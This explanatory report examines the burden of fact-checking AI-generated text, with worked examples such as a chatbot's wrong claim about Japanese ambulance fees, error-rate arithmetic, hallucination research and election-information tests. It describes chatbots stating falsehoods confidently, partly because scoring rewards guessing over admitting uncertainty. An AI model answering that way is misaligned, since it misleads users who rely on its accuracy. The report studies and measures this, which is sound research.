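# The cost of checking AI-generated explanations, and how their errors spread

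## What it means to check an explanation

Explanatory text is writing meant to help readers understand a subject, such as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial, a report or a chatbot's answer to a question. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce it on almost any subject within seconds. Checking, or verifying, the text means comparing it with outside evidence, usually one statement at a time, to find out whether it is true.

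*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from eleven language models to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one model answered that there is normally a fee and that the number to dial is 119. The number is right, but ambulances in Japan are free. The wording doesn't show which statement is wrong, and a reader who has never lived in Japan has no particular reason to doubt one more than the other.

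To find the mistake, that reader first has to doubt the claim about the fee. Then they need an authoritative source, which here means a Japanese ministry, a fire department or a city government. Skimming news reports could easily convince them that the model was right. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the city of Matsusaka had begun to collect ¥7,700 (about $50) from patients who arrive by ambulance at any of three hospitals and turn out not to need admission. Lead Stories' *Japan Did NOT Decide To Charge Ambulance Fee* (2024) checked a TikTok video that made much the same claim as the model's answer. It consulted a local newspaper's account of the mayor's press conference, the health ministry's explanation of the charge and the city's own website, and concluded that emergency ambulances remained free. The ¥7,700 is a hospital charge, an extension of one that large hospitals already collect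 from patients without a referral.

The reader probably can't defend the model's answer by counting the hospital charge as an ambulance fee, because of the word "normally". In Ibaraki, another prefecture with such a charge, 3.8 percent of people taken to a large hospital by ambulance from December 2024 to May 2025 had to pay it (Ibaraki Prefecture, 2025). To check one short sentence, the reader has had to suspect an error, choose sources, read carefully what the charge is for, and find a figure.

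### Claims and error rates

A claim, often called an atomic claim by researchers, is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires that an atomic claim cannot be split into simpler claims, keeps the meaning of the original sentence, can be verified, and makes sense without the text around it. "It costs money there" fails the last requirement until someone specifies what "it" and "there" refer to.

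In practice, the boundaries between claims are unclear. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which can be counted as one claim or as three (the medal, the venue and the date). It also cites a comparison in which one splitting method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9.

This affects the error rate, the share of checkable claims in a text that are false. If a biography contains two false claims that neither method splits further, its error rate is about 10 percent with the coarser split and about 6 percent with the finer one.

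An error rate can also differ greatly from the share of texts that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, and errors are independent, a text of *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 percent and 20 claims, that probability is 64 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, but a long text with a low error rate can still be likely to contain an error.

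Some sentences look like claims but can't be checked. Niwa and colleagues give the example that the Japanese government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students, which can't be checked because "large" has no stated comparison. Giving the figure as 22.2 billion yen would make the statement checkable. Other claims assert a fact that checkers can't settle from the sources at hand, such as the exact minute at which the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born. Annotators put 29 percent of the statements in the collection into this undecided group. Of the claims they could settle, about one in five was false. The answers came from 2023 and 2024 models.

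Niwa and colleagues also attach a date to every verdict, because the answers to 46 percent of the questions in the collection can change over time. The verdict on ambulance fees, for example, holds for February 15, 2026.

Finally, an error rate counts every claim equally. The false statement about the fee was the answer to the question, but it counts no more than a wrong detail about, say, the colour of the ambulance would. Only about a quarter of the statements in the collection answered the question directly, so an answer can have a fairly low error rate and still be wrong on the one point the reader asked about.

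### How a model produces a sentence

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, so they carry a lot of information about the world, and the likely continuation of a factual sentence is often true. But no step in this process looks up Japanese ambulance charges. "Incurs a fee" and "is free of charge" both fit the sentence grammatically, and the same computation can produce either.

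Many chatbots now run a web search first and add the results to the text the model continues. This gives the model better material, but it still writes sentences in the same way, and nothing guarantees that they match the pages it found.

A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy* defines AI hallucinations as inaccurate outputs that appear plausible, and separates them from ordinary human misinformation because the system neither understands accuracy nor intends to deceive. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Caulfield objects to the broad use of the word because, in Caulfield's view, people who say "hallucination" stop asking what went wrong. Caulfield, who has taught fact-checking for about fifteen years, finds that most errors of chatbots with web search have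 a traceable cause, such as confusing two separate things or trusting a poor source too much.

That seems right as advice to a checker. If the ambulance answer came from confusion with the hospital charge, a reader who knew this would know which other sentences to distrust. But the sentence is false whether or not that was the cause, and the reader can't identify the cause from the sentence alone.

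### Truth, source support and completeness

A reader may want to know whether each claim is true, whether each cited source supports its claim, or whether the text as a whole is fair and complete. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Source support means that a cited source exists and contains what the text cites it for. Wikipedia has a similar policy, called verifiability. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), from Wiki Education, an organisation that brings university classes to Wikipedia editing, explains that a reader who clicks through to the source should find the claim there. The crudest failure is a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a subtler failure, in which a plausible sentence cites a real and relevant source that does not contain the information.

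One example comes from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company generates with its chatbot Grok. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) looked at the entry on the Canadian singer Feist. The entry says her father died in May 2021 and cites a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which cannot support a claim about 2021. The date may still be correct, but a reader can't tell from the bad citation whether it is.

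The same PolitiFact article also contained a mistake. Grokipedia had included, without a citation, the claim that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel Prize ceremony. Tuquero originally wrote that this appeared to be wrong, because the prize in medicine had come first in recent years. Caulfield checked the programme and a video of the ceremony and found that physics does come first. Medicine comes first in the October announcements, two months before the ceremony. PolitiFact confirmed the order with the Nobel Foundation and removed the passage from its article.

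Grokipedia's claim was true but had no source. Another writer had repeated PolitiFact's finding and cited PolitiFact. The cited article existed and contained exactly what the writer took from it, but the claim was false. Checking citations is often quicker than checking facts, but it can only show that a source supports a claim, and the source may be wrong.

Suppose every statement in an answer about Japanese ambulances is correct, including that they are free and that the number is 119, and each statement links to a government page that supports it. Somebody in Ibaraki with a scraped knee reads the answer, calls an ambulance, and gets a bill at the hospital. The prefecture lists a scraped knee, along with persistent hiccups, among its examples of calls that led to a charge. Ibaraki Prefecture (2026) insists that the charge does not make ambulances a paid service, so the answer contains no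 false claim, but it misled the reader by leaving out the charge.

Checking a text claim by claim will not find an omission, because there is no sentence to check. The checker has to know what should have been there, and a newcomer to the subject usually doesn't. About the only remedy is to read an independently written account of the same subject and notice what it covers that the first one lacks. Even then, the checker has to judge whether the missing material matters to the reader. For example, "it's free, dial 119" leaves out nothing that matters to someone with chest pain.

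### The verification burden and Brandolini's law

The verification burden of a text is all the time, money and expertise needed to check it, whoever supplies them. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, describes the difficulty of checking in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). A writer generally knows when a piece is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether the text contains an error, where it might be or what form it would take, and so has no obvious point to stop. *AI Debt* points out that the person who bears the burden is often not the person who used the AI.

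People often describe the imbalance between writing and checking with Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, which says that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote this on Twitter in January 2013, when he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a television talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi.

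The factor of ten in Brandolini's law did not come from any data. Effectiviology, in *Brandolini's Law*, calls the law a general observation and offers a more cautious version, that bullshit *often* takes more energy to refute than to create. Some false claims are quicker to refute than they were to make.

The adage is also about refuting a statement, which is a slightly different job from checking an explanation. Someone refuting a statement already believes it is false and wants to convince other people. A checker doesn't know at the start which claims are true, and so has to spend effort on the true ones as well. If a text is mostly accurate, most of the work goes into confirming true claims.

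### What polished prose used to show

Readers have never checked everything and have long relied on rough signs of quality, such as clear, well-organised prose. Such prose took time to write, so it was evidence that somebody had spent time on the subject. The evidence was weak, because even diligent authors make mistakes and some careless ones write well. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) says that polish in a research paper at least suggested that the author had thought about the presentation, but now every manuscript can look equally professional.

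Economists theorize that a signal is informative when it is easier to send for people who have the quality it indicates, because others then don't find it worth the effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* by measuring how closely applications on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs, were tailored to each job. Before language models were widely used, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into their applications tended to tailor them more closely and were more likely to complete the job.

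Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Job applications are not explanations, but the mechanism depends on good writing taking effort, whatever the text is about.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence closer to explanatory text. It covers 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. It scores the complexity of their writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and uses later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance in papers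 with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

These are correlations. The method for detecting AI assistance works from abstracts and misses authors who edit heavily, and the data end in June 2024, so they provide little evidence about papers people write with current models. Complexity also differs somewhat from polish. Still, the result is what one would expect once anyone can produce fluent, technical-sounding prose with little effort. A reader of the ambulance answer could not tell from its style whether it was accurate, and had to check a Japanese government website.

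## How generated explanations go wrong, and how often

How hard it is to catch a false statement depends largely on the kind of error. Some can be found with a single web search, while others go unnoticed even when a reader checks every sentence.

### Errors from easy to hard to find

A fabricated reference is usually the easiest error to catch, because the reader only has to look for the work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and each of the three chatbots named a different university. A library catalogue would show that Kalai wrote no dissertation under any of these titles.

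A dead link doesn't prove that a reference was invented, since the page may once have existed. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references from nine chatbots in July 2025 and gave both invented references and dead links the lowest scores for accuracy and relevance.

Wrong dates, numbers and names take more work to check, because the subject is real and the rest of the sentence may be true. Before the November 2026 American midterms, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A voter could look up the date on an official website, but could register too late if they believed Claude's answer.

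To find out that a real source doesn't support a claim, the reader has to open the source and read it. Grokipedia cited a 2017 song ranking for a death in 2021, an error that was unusually easy to spot because the ranking came out before the death. More often the source covers the right subject, and the reader has to read all of it to conclude that the statement isn't there.

An outdated claim can pass that test. Before Matsusaka's hospitals began billing some ambulance patients, a local guide for visitors could have correctly stated that there was no such charge. If a chatbot repeats that claim today, its answer has a real source that supports it. The reader needs a newer source to find the error, and nothing in the old one suggests looking for one.

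Faulty causal and logical steps are harder still to check, because every fact in the sentence may be correct. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the impeachment of President Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A reader can quickly confirm that the House of Representatives impeached Johnson, but whether this set a precedent depends on what later politicians did and why.

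Song and colleagues also had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims and contradicted fewer than 3 percent. They neither supported nor contradicted the other 42 percent or so, sometimes because they didn't confirm the connection between the parts of a claim. The models date from 2024, but these proportions probably depend as much on what search results contain as on the models.

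Missing qualifications are the hardest errors to find. An otherwise correct answer about Japanese ambulances, for example, left out the hospital charge. Instructions for voting by post can likewise be accurate but omit a step required for the ballot to count. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

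### Why models produce confident falsehoods

A developer first trains a language model to imitate a large body of text (pretraining) and then adjusts its behaviour (post-training). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose somebody mixes valid statements with random false ones, half and half, and asks which are which. A language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count the likely ones as valid and the unlikely ones as false. A model that almost never wrote falsehoods would do well. So if the test is too hard to pass, the model must sometimes write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

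error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between how often the model and the training text produce statements that the model rates as likely. Both corrections tend to be small. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny. Pretraining keeps *δ* low because a model with a large gap could imitate the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

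Birthdays are hard for a model to get right because they follow no pattern. Einstein's appears many times in the training text, but a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, we should expect at least 20 percent of the birthdays the model gives to be wrong.

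Facts that appear only once in a model's training text indicate how many never appear at all. If a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, the chance that the next item will be new is about a fifth, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only produce a plausible date. Readers are therefore most exposed to errors on obscure subjects, where they also have the fewest independent sources to check.

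A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" only when its answer would probably be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns more on average (0.1 points) than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

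Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. (The paper gives the penalty at 75 percent as two points, but its own formula gives three.)

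The mathematics defines truth differently than a fact-checker would. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming error-free training text, and they expect the mistakes in real text to raise the error rate. Their bound explains why errors arise, but not how often a particular chatbot is wrong.

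The claim about post-training is easier to check against evidence. If models guess because of how developers train and score them, different models should guess at different rates. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50 percent. It reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by the commentator karozieminski, gives the April 2026 rates as 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

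By late 2026 the lowest rate was 4 percent, for a version of Gemini 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The questions changed in October, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that developers can train models to guess much less. The difference doesn't show that benchmark scoring made them guess, because the survey of ten benchmarks covers how researchers grade finished models, and developers may reward something else in training.

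### Short factual questions

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the current version of AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects such as law, health, business and software. It answers 79 percent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. So it answers about 12 percent wrongly, more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9 percent.

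A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. A model that knows little can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so a 12 percent error rate probably overstates how often Fable 5.2 would be wrong about everyday matters. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises a test of obscure facts drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had the lowest share of wrong answers, 12.1 percent, and often answered "unsure".

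### Long answers

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and had another AI model with web access grade the answers. About 0.8 percent of the claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of the answers had at least one major error, AIgazine reports. Without web browsing, 10.9 percent of the answers had at least one, according to CCStartup (2026).

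If the errors were independent and all major, answers of about seven claims each would produce this pair of figures. Many ChatGPT answers contain more claims than that, so the errors probably clustered in some answers or included many minor ones. The grader may also have missed some errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test of a much newer model, using conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, so they aren't comparable with the 5.8 percent for GPT-5.2. The rate for ordinary prompts has probably fallen since GPT-5.2, but this test can't show by how much.

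### News, elections and reports with web search

The best-known test of chatbots on current events is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

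That figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not the share of answers with a false statement. Sourcing problems were the most common. Library Learning Space reports that 31 percent of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, while 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. Gemini had a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

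The BBC had run an earlier round on its own, so the BBC-graded answers from the two rounds can be compared like for like. The share with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, according to the EBU. The EBU also said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

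In 2026, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) treats this result as confirmation that chatbots had not improved since an older test of 200 queries. But the two tests used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether chatbots got better or worse.

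The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, which the broadcaster NPR covered in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The researchers asked about 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the results for October. Among answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of faulty answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Across all topics, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

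Anthropic objected that part of the test used its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the web version and found them comparable.

The objection is plausible. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that, after an earlier test, Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot before the API. Anthropic also found in its own tests that two Claude models searched the web on 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms, and a version that searched less often would presumably give more outdated answers. The nonprofit did check for a difference, but its comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

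The dispute mainly affects Claude's own figure. If each service supplied an equal share of the answers, leaving Claude out would lower the overall rate only from 13.9 to about 11 percent.

Voter guides are closer to research reports, because the chatbot has to find and combine many facts about one address. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides, covering every county in the United States. The guides were often wrong. A ChatGPT guide for a Missouri address included a US Senate race that wasn't on the ballot, and a Claude guide for a Wyoming address listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that had apparently used AI. Web search can correct a model's outdated knowledge, but it can also introduce errors that the model would not have produced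 alone.

### The arithmetic of length

The chance that a text contains no false claims falls quickly as the number of claims *n* grows, even at a low error rate *e*. If errors are independent, that chance is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Song and colleagues counted about 1.7 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's explanations for laypeople and 1.9 in its answers to history questions. At those rates, 11 claims make about six sentences and 300 claims make a long report. The table gives the chance that a text contains no false claims.

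| Error rate per claim | 11 claims | 50 claims | 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 5% | 57% | 8% | less than 0.001% |

Cutting the error rate from 5 to 1 percent makes a short answer fairly safe, but a long report will still almost certainly contain a mistake. A report with 300 claims has an even chance of being free of mistakes only if the error rate is no higher than about one claim in 430.

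In practice, errors cluster. A voter guide that puts an address in the wrong district will probably list several wrong candidates, and an answer about an obscure person is more likely to contain several mistakes than one about Einstein. Suppose errors always come in blocks of three claims. A text of 300 claims has 100 blocks, and if each block has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance of a flawless text is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, compared with 5 percent if errors were independent. Texts still average three false claims, but fewer texts contain errors, and those that do contain 4.7 on average instead of 3.2. A checker who finds one error then has good reason to suspect the claims around it.

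Without an assumption about how errors cluster, we can infer little from the error rate about how many texts are flawless. If each text has 11 claims and 5 percent of all claims are wrong, the share of flawless texts could be anywhere from 45 percent, if no text has more than one error, to 95 percent, if all the errors fall in texts where every claim is wrong. With 300 claims per text and a 1 percent error rate, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 99 percent.

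Long texts by people are rarely flawless either. In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to review 42 pairs of entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in Britannica, about three per entry. Britannica disputed the findings. A generated text with 300 claims and a 1 percent error rate would also contain three false claims on average. The comparison is loose, because the experts counted omissions and the entries varied in length.

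Published error rates can be mislabelled. CCStartup's article on Claude Opus 4.7 reports scores of about 90 percent on tests where a higher score is better, but calls them hallucination rates. Anyone who believed that label would conclude that the model was wrong about nine times out of ten.

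## The steps of checking a text and what they cost

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early procedure for checking language models' answers claim by claim. It has eight steps, from splitting an answer into claims to rewriting the answer. Ten people familiar with fact-checking applied it to 94 answers from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Later projects follow much the same order but automate some of the steps.

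### Splitting the text and restoring context

One of the ChatGPT answers contains the claim that Canada is a constitutional monarchy "and as such, it does not have a king". A checker can treat this as one claim or split it into two. If it is split, the first claim is true and the second is false, because Charles III has been king of Canada since 2022. But the reasoning that connects them is also wrong, since a constitutional monarchy can have a king, and a checker who looks at each claim alone will miss this mistake.

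People don't always split a text into the same claims. For *VISTA* (2025), annotators corrected lists of claims that software had extracted from chatbot replies. On average, about three quarters of the claims that appeared on either of two annotators' lists appeared on both. The annotators started from the same draft lists, so people who split a text from scratch would probably agree less.

Each claim then has to make sense by itself. A checker can easily fix "It does not have a king" by replacing "It" with "Canada". A harder sentence in the same answer calls Elizabeth II the queen of "15 other Commonwealth realms". A checker who drops "other" changes the total from 16 to 15, because the 15 didn't include Canada. Wang and colleagues suggest rewriting the claim as 16 realms including Canada.

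Software can now do both steps quickly and fairly well. Niwa and colleagues, who collected the answers about Japanese rumours, including the one about ambulance fees, used a small language model for both steps. Their annotators found only 20 of the resulting 1,952 claims too garbled to judge.

### Choosing which claims to check

Wang and colleagues left out opinions and facts too obvious to need checking, such as the sun rising in the east. This saved them almost no work, because 661 of their 678 claims remained. Their annotators also rated how important each claim was to the answer, and put 62 percent in the top group.

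Niwa and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a claim as central only if it would stand on its own as a full or partial answer to the question. About a quarter of the claims pass, so a reader in a hurry could check only those.

That reader would miss most of the errors. Of the 250 false claims in the collection, 70 were central, 172 gave supplementary information and eight were irrelevant to the question. About 22 percent of the central claims that annotators could settle were false, and the rate was about the same for supplementary claims. A claim's importance therefore doesn't help predict whether it is true, though an error in a central claim usually does more harm.

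### Searching and judging the source

Searching for evidence takes the most time. When Wang and colleagues first tried the whole procedure by hand, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. That included typing the results into a data file, but finding evidence took longest, especially on subjects the annotator didn't know. They then built a tool that split the text, searched Google and offered five passages for each claim. With the tool, an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes.

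About 62 percent of the tool's passages had nothing to do with the claim, and annotators had to search again themselves for 222 of the 661 claims. The published counts imply that the tool's passages were enough for about three quarters of the true claims but only about half of the false ones. A likely reason is that a page stating a true fact is often easy to find, whereas people rarely publish a page to deny something nobody has said. A checker who finds nothing after several searches can't tell whether the claim is false or just obscure.

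Programs that check references also spend much of their time retrieving sources. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes one that tests whether the works cited in a scientific manuscript support the claims it cites them for. The program took a median of 11 minutes per paper, for about 60 claims, and typically spent more than 65 percent of that time retrieving the cited works. Downloading PDFs was slow, and outside databases limited how fast the program could send requests.

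Once the checker has found a page, they have to decide whether to trust it. For a claim about which planets have land, the tool in *Factcheck-Bench* returned a Reddit thread in which players of the video game Destiny discuss how a city could exist on Neptune. Niwa and colleagues avoided such pages by listing 1,397 acceptable web domains in advance, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites, which might already have given a verdict on the claim. They also left out PDFs, because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. An ordinary reader can't always skip PDFs, since many official rules and statistics are published only in that format.

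A list of domains isn't enough to judge sources, because pages on the same site differ in quality and good sources sometimes contradict each other. Wang and colleagues tell annotators to consider the number and reliability of the sources on each side. Counting sources helps little if they copied from one another, as when another writer repeated PolitiFact's mistake about the Nobel ceremony.

### Comparing the claim with the source

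A source may support only part of a claim. For example, a page that calls Elon Musk the CEO of SpaceX doesn't show whether he is also its founder and chief engineer.

A claim can also be broader than the evidence for it. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims for testing fact-checking software, labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind this label found no convincing link between breast cancer and common variants of the gene. It also found that carriers of one rare mutation had roughly twice the odds of the disease, but the sample was too small to be sure. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) noticed the mismatch because their fact-checking software disagreed with SciFact.

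Such problems are fairly common even in collections that researchers treat as answer keys. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from 14 collections, each consisting of a statement and a document that might support it. At least 6.7 percent had the wrong verdict, and another 9.1 percent had no clear one. They sorted the unclear examples by cause:

- In 38 percent, the document was incomplete or indirect. It might give only part of a person's name, for instance, where the statement gives the full name.
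- In 30 percent, the wording had more than one reasonable reading.
- In 20 percent, the verdict depended on outside knowledge. One statement follows from its document only for readers who know that Manchester United are nicknamed the Red Devils.
- In 10 percent, it depended on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

The remaining few fitted none of these groups.

### Reaching and recording a verdict

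The usual verdicts are true, false and undecided. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged the same claims from the same evidence and gave the same label to about 78 percent of them. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected if each person handed out their usual mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here it was 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56 percent of the claims.

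On the claims where the same two people agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 percent of the "supported" verdicts from VERISCORE, the automated method of Song and colleagues, but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones. An "unsupported" verdict may often mean only that the program failed to find the right page.

Much of the disagreement between people is about when to call a claim undecided. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), annotators agreed on 72 percent of 40 difficult cases, for a kappa of 0.55. If a source contradicts part of a claim, a strict checker may call the evidence insufficient while another calls the claim false. Checkers seem to know which of their verdicts are unreliable. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement on claims where at least one annotator felt unsure fell to 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, runs from 0 for chance to 1 for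 perfect agreement.

Even verdicts that people have discussed and agreed on can be doubtful. Wang and colleagues had two annotators reach a consensus on every claim and brought in a third person for the hardest step. When Huang and colleagues ran their software on 200 of these claims, its verdicts differed from the human ones on 36. In a second round of checking, people attributed about 22 of the 36 differences to ambiguous claims or questionable human verdicts, and the rest to mistakes by the software.

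Niwa and colleagues had three annotators judge each claim, and called a claim undecided only if none of the three found a passage that settled it. This still left 29 percent of the claims undecided, and one person working alone would presumably have left more open. Claims that something has not happened needed a special rule, because there may be no page that says so. Annotators accepted such a claim if none of their pages mentioned the event. For example, one answer stated that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. The rule is reasonable for a national weather agency, whose announcements get a lot of coverage, but would be risky for a little-known organisation.

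Annotators normally recorded the web address, the deciding passage and the time for each settled claim. Such a record makes a second check much easier. Niwa and colleagues gave two more people 50 of the claims with the recorded passages, and both reached the original verdict on 94 percent.

### Repairing the text

Wang and colleagues let annotators correct a false claim by deleting all or part of it, or by replacing part of it. They ask for the smallest change that removes the error, so that the text keeps its style and gains no new claims that would need checking.

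Small edits can create new errors. One example answer in *Factcheck-Bench* describes Barack Obama as the first black president, born in Honolulu. It then describes Donald Trump as the second black president, and the next sentence begins "He was born in New York City". If an editor deletes only the false sentence about Trump, "He" refers to Obama, and the text gives Obama two birthplaces.

The checker has to reread the sentences around every change and recheck any whose meaning has shifted. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole answer avoids clumsy joins, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can introduce new hallucinations. If the text opens with a false claim and the rest depends on it, the checker may be unable to save any of it.

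### The cost of checking 170 answers

Niwa and colleagues provide the best recent figures for the cost of these steps, because they reported what they spent to build their collection, JSFactCheckBench. It contains 170 answers, two to each of 85 questions, with 1 to 24 claims per answer and 11.3 on average. They hired a professional annotation company in Japan, and three of its workers each judged every claim. This took 294 hours of work and cost 2.3 million yen ($14,632), or about $50 an hour.

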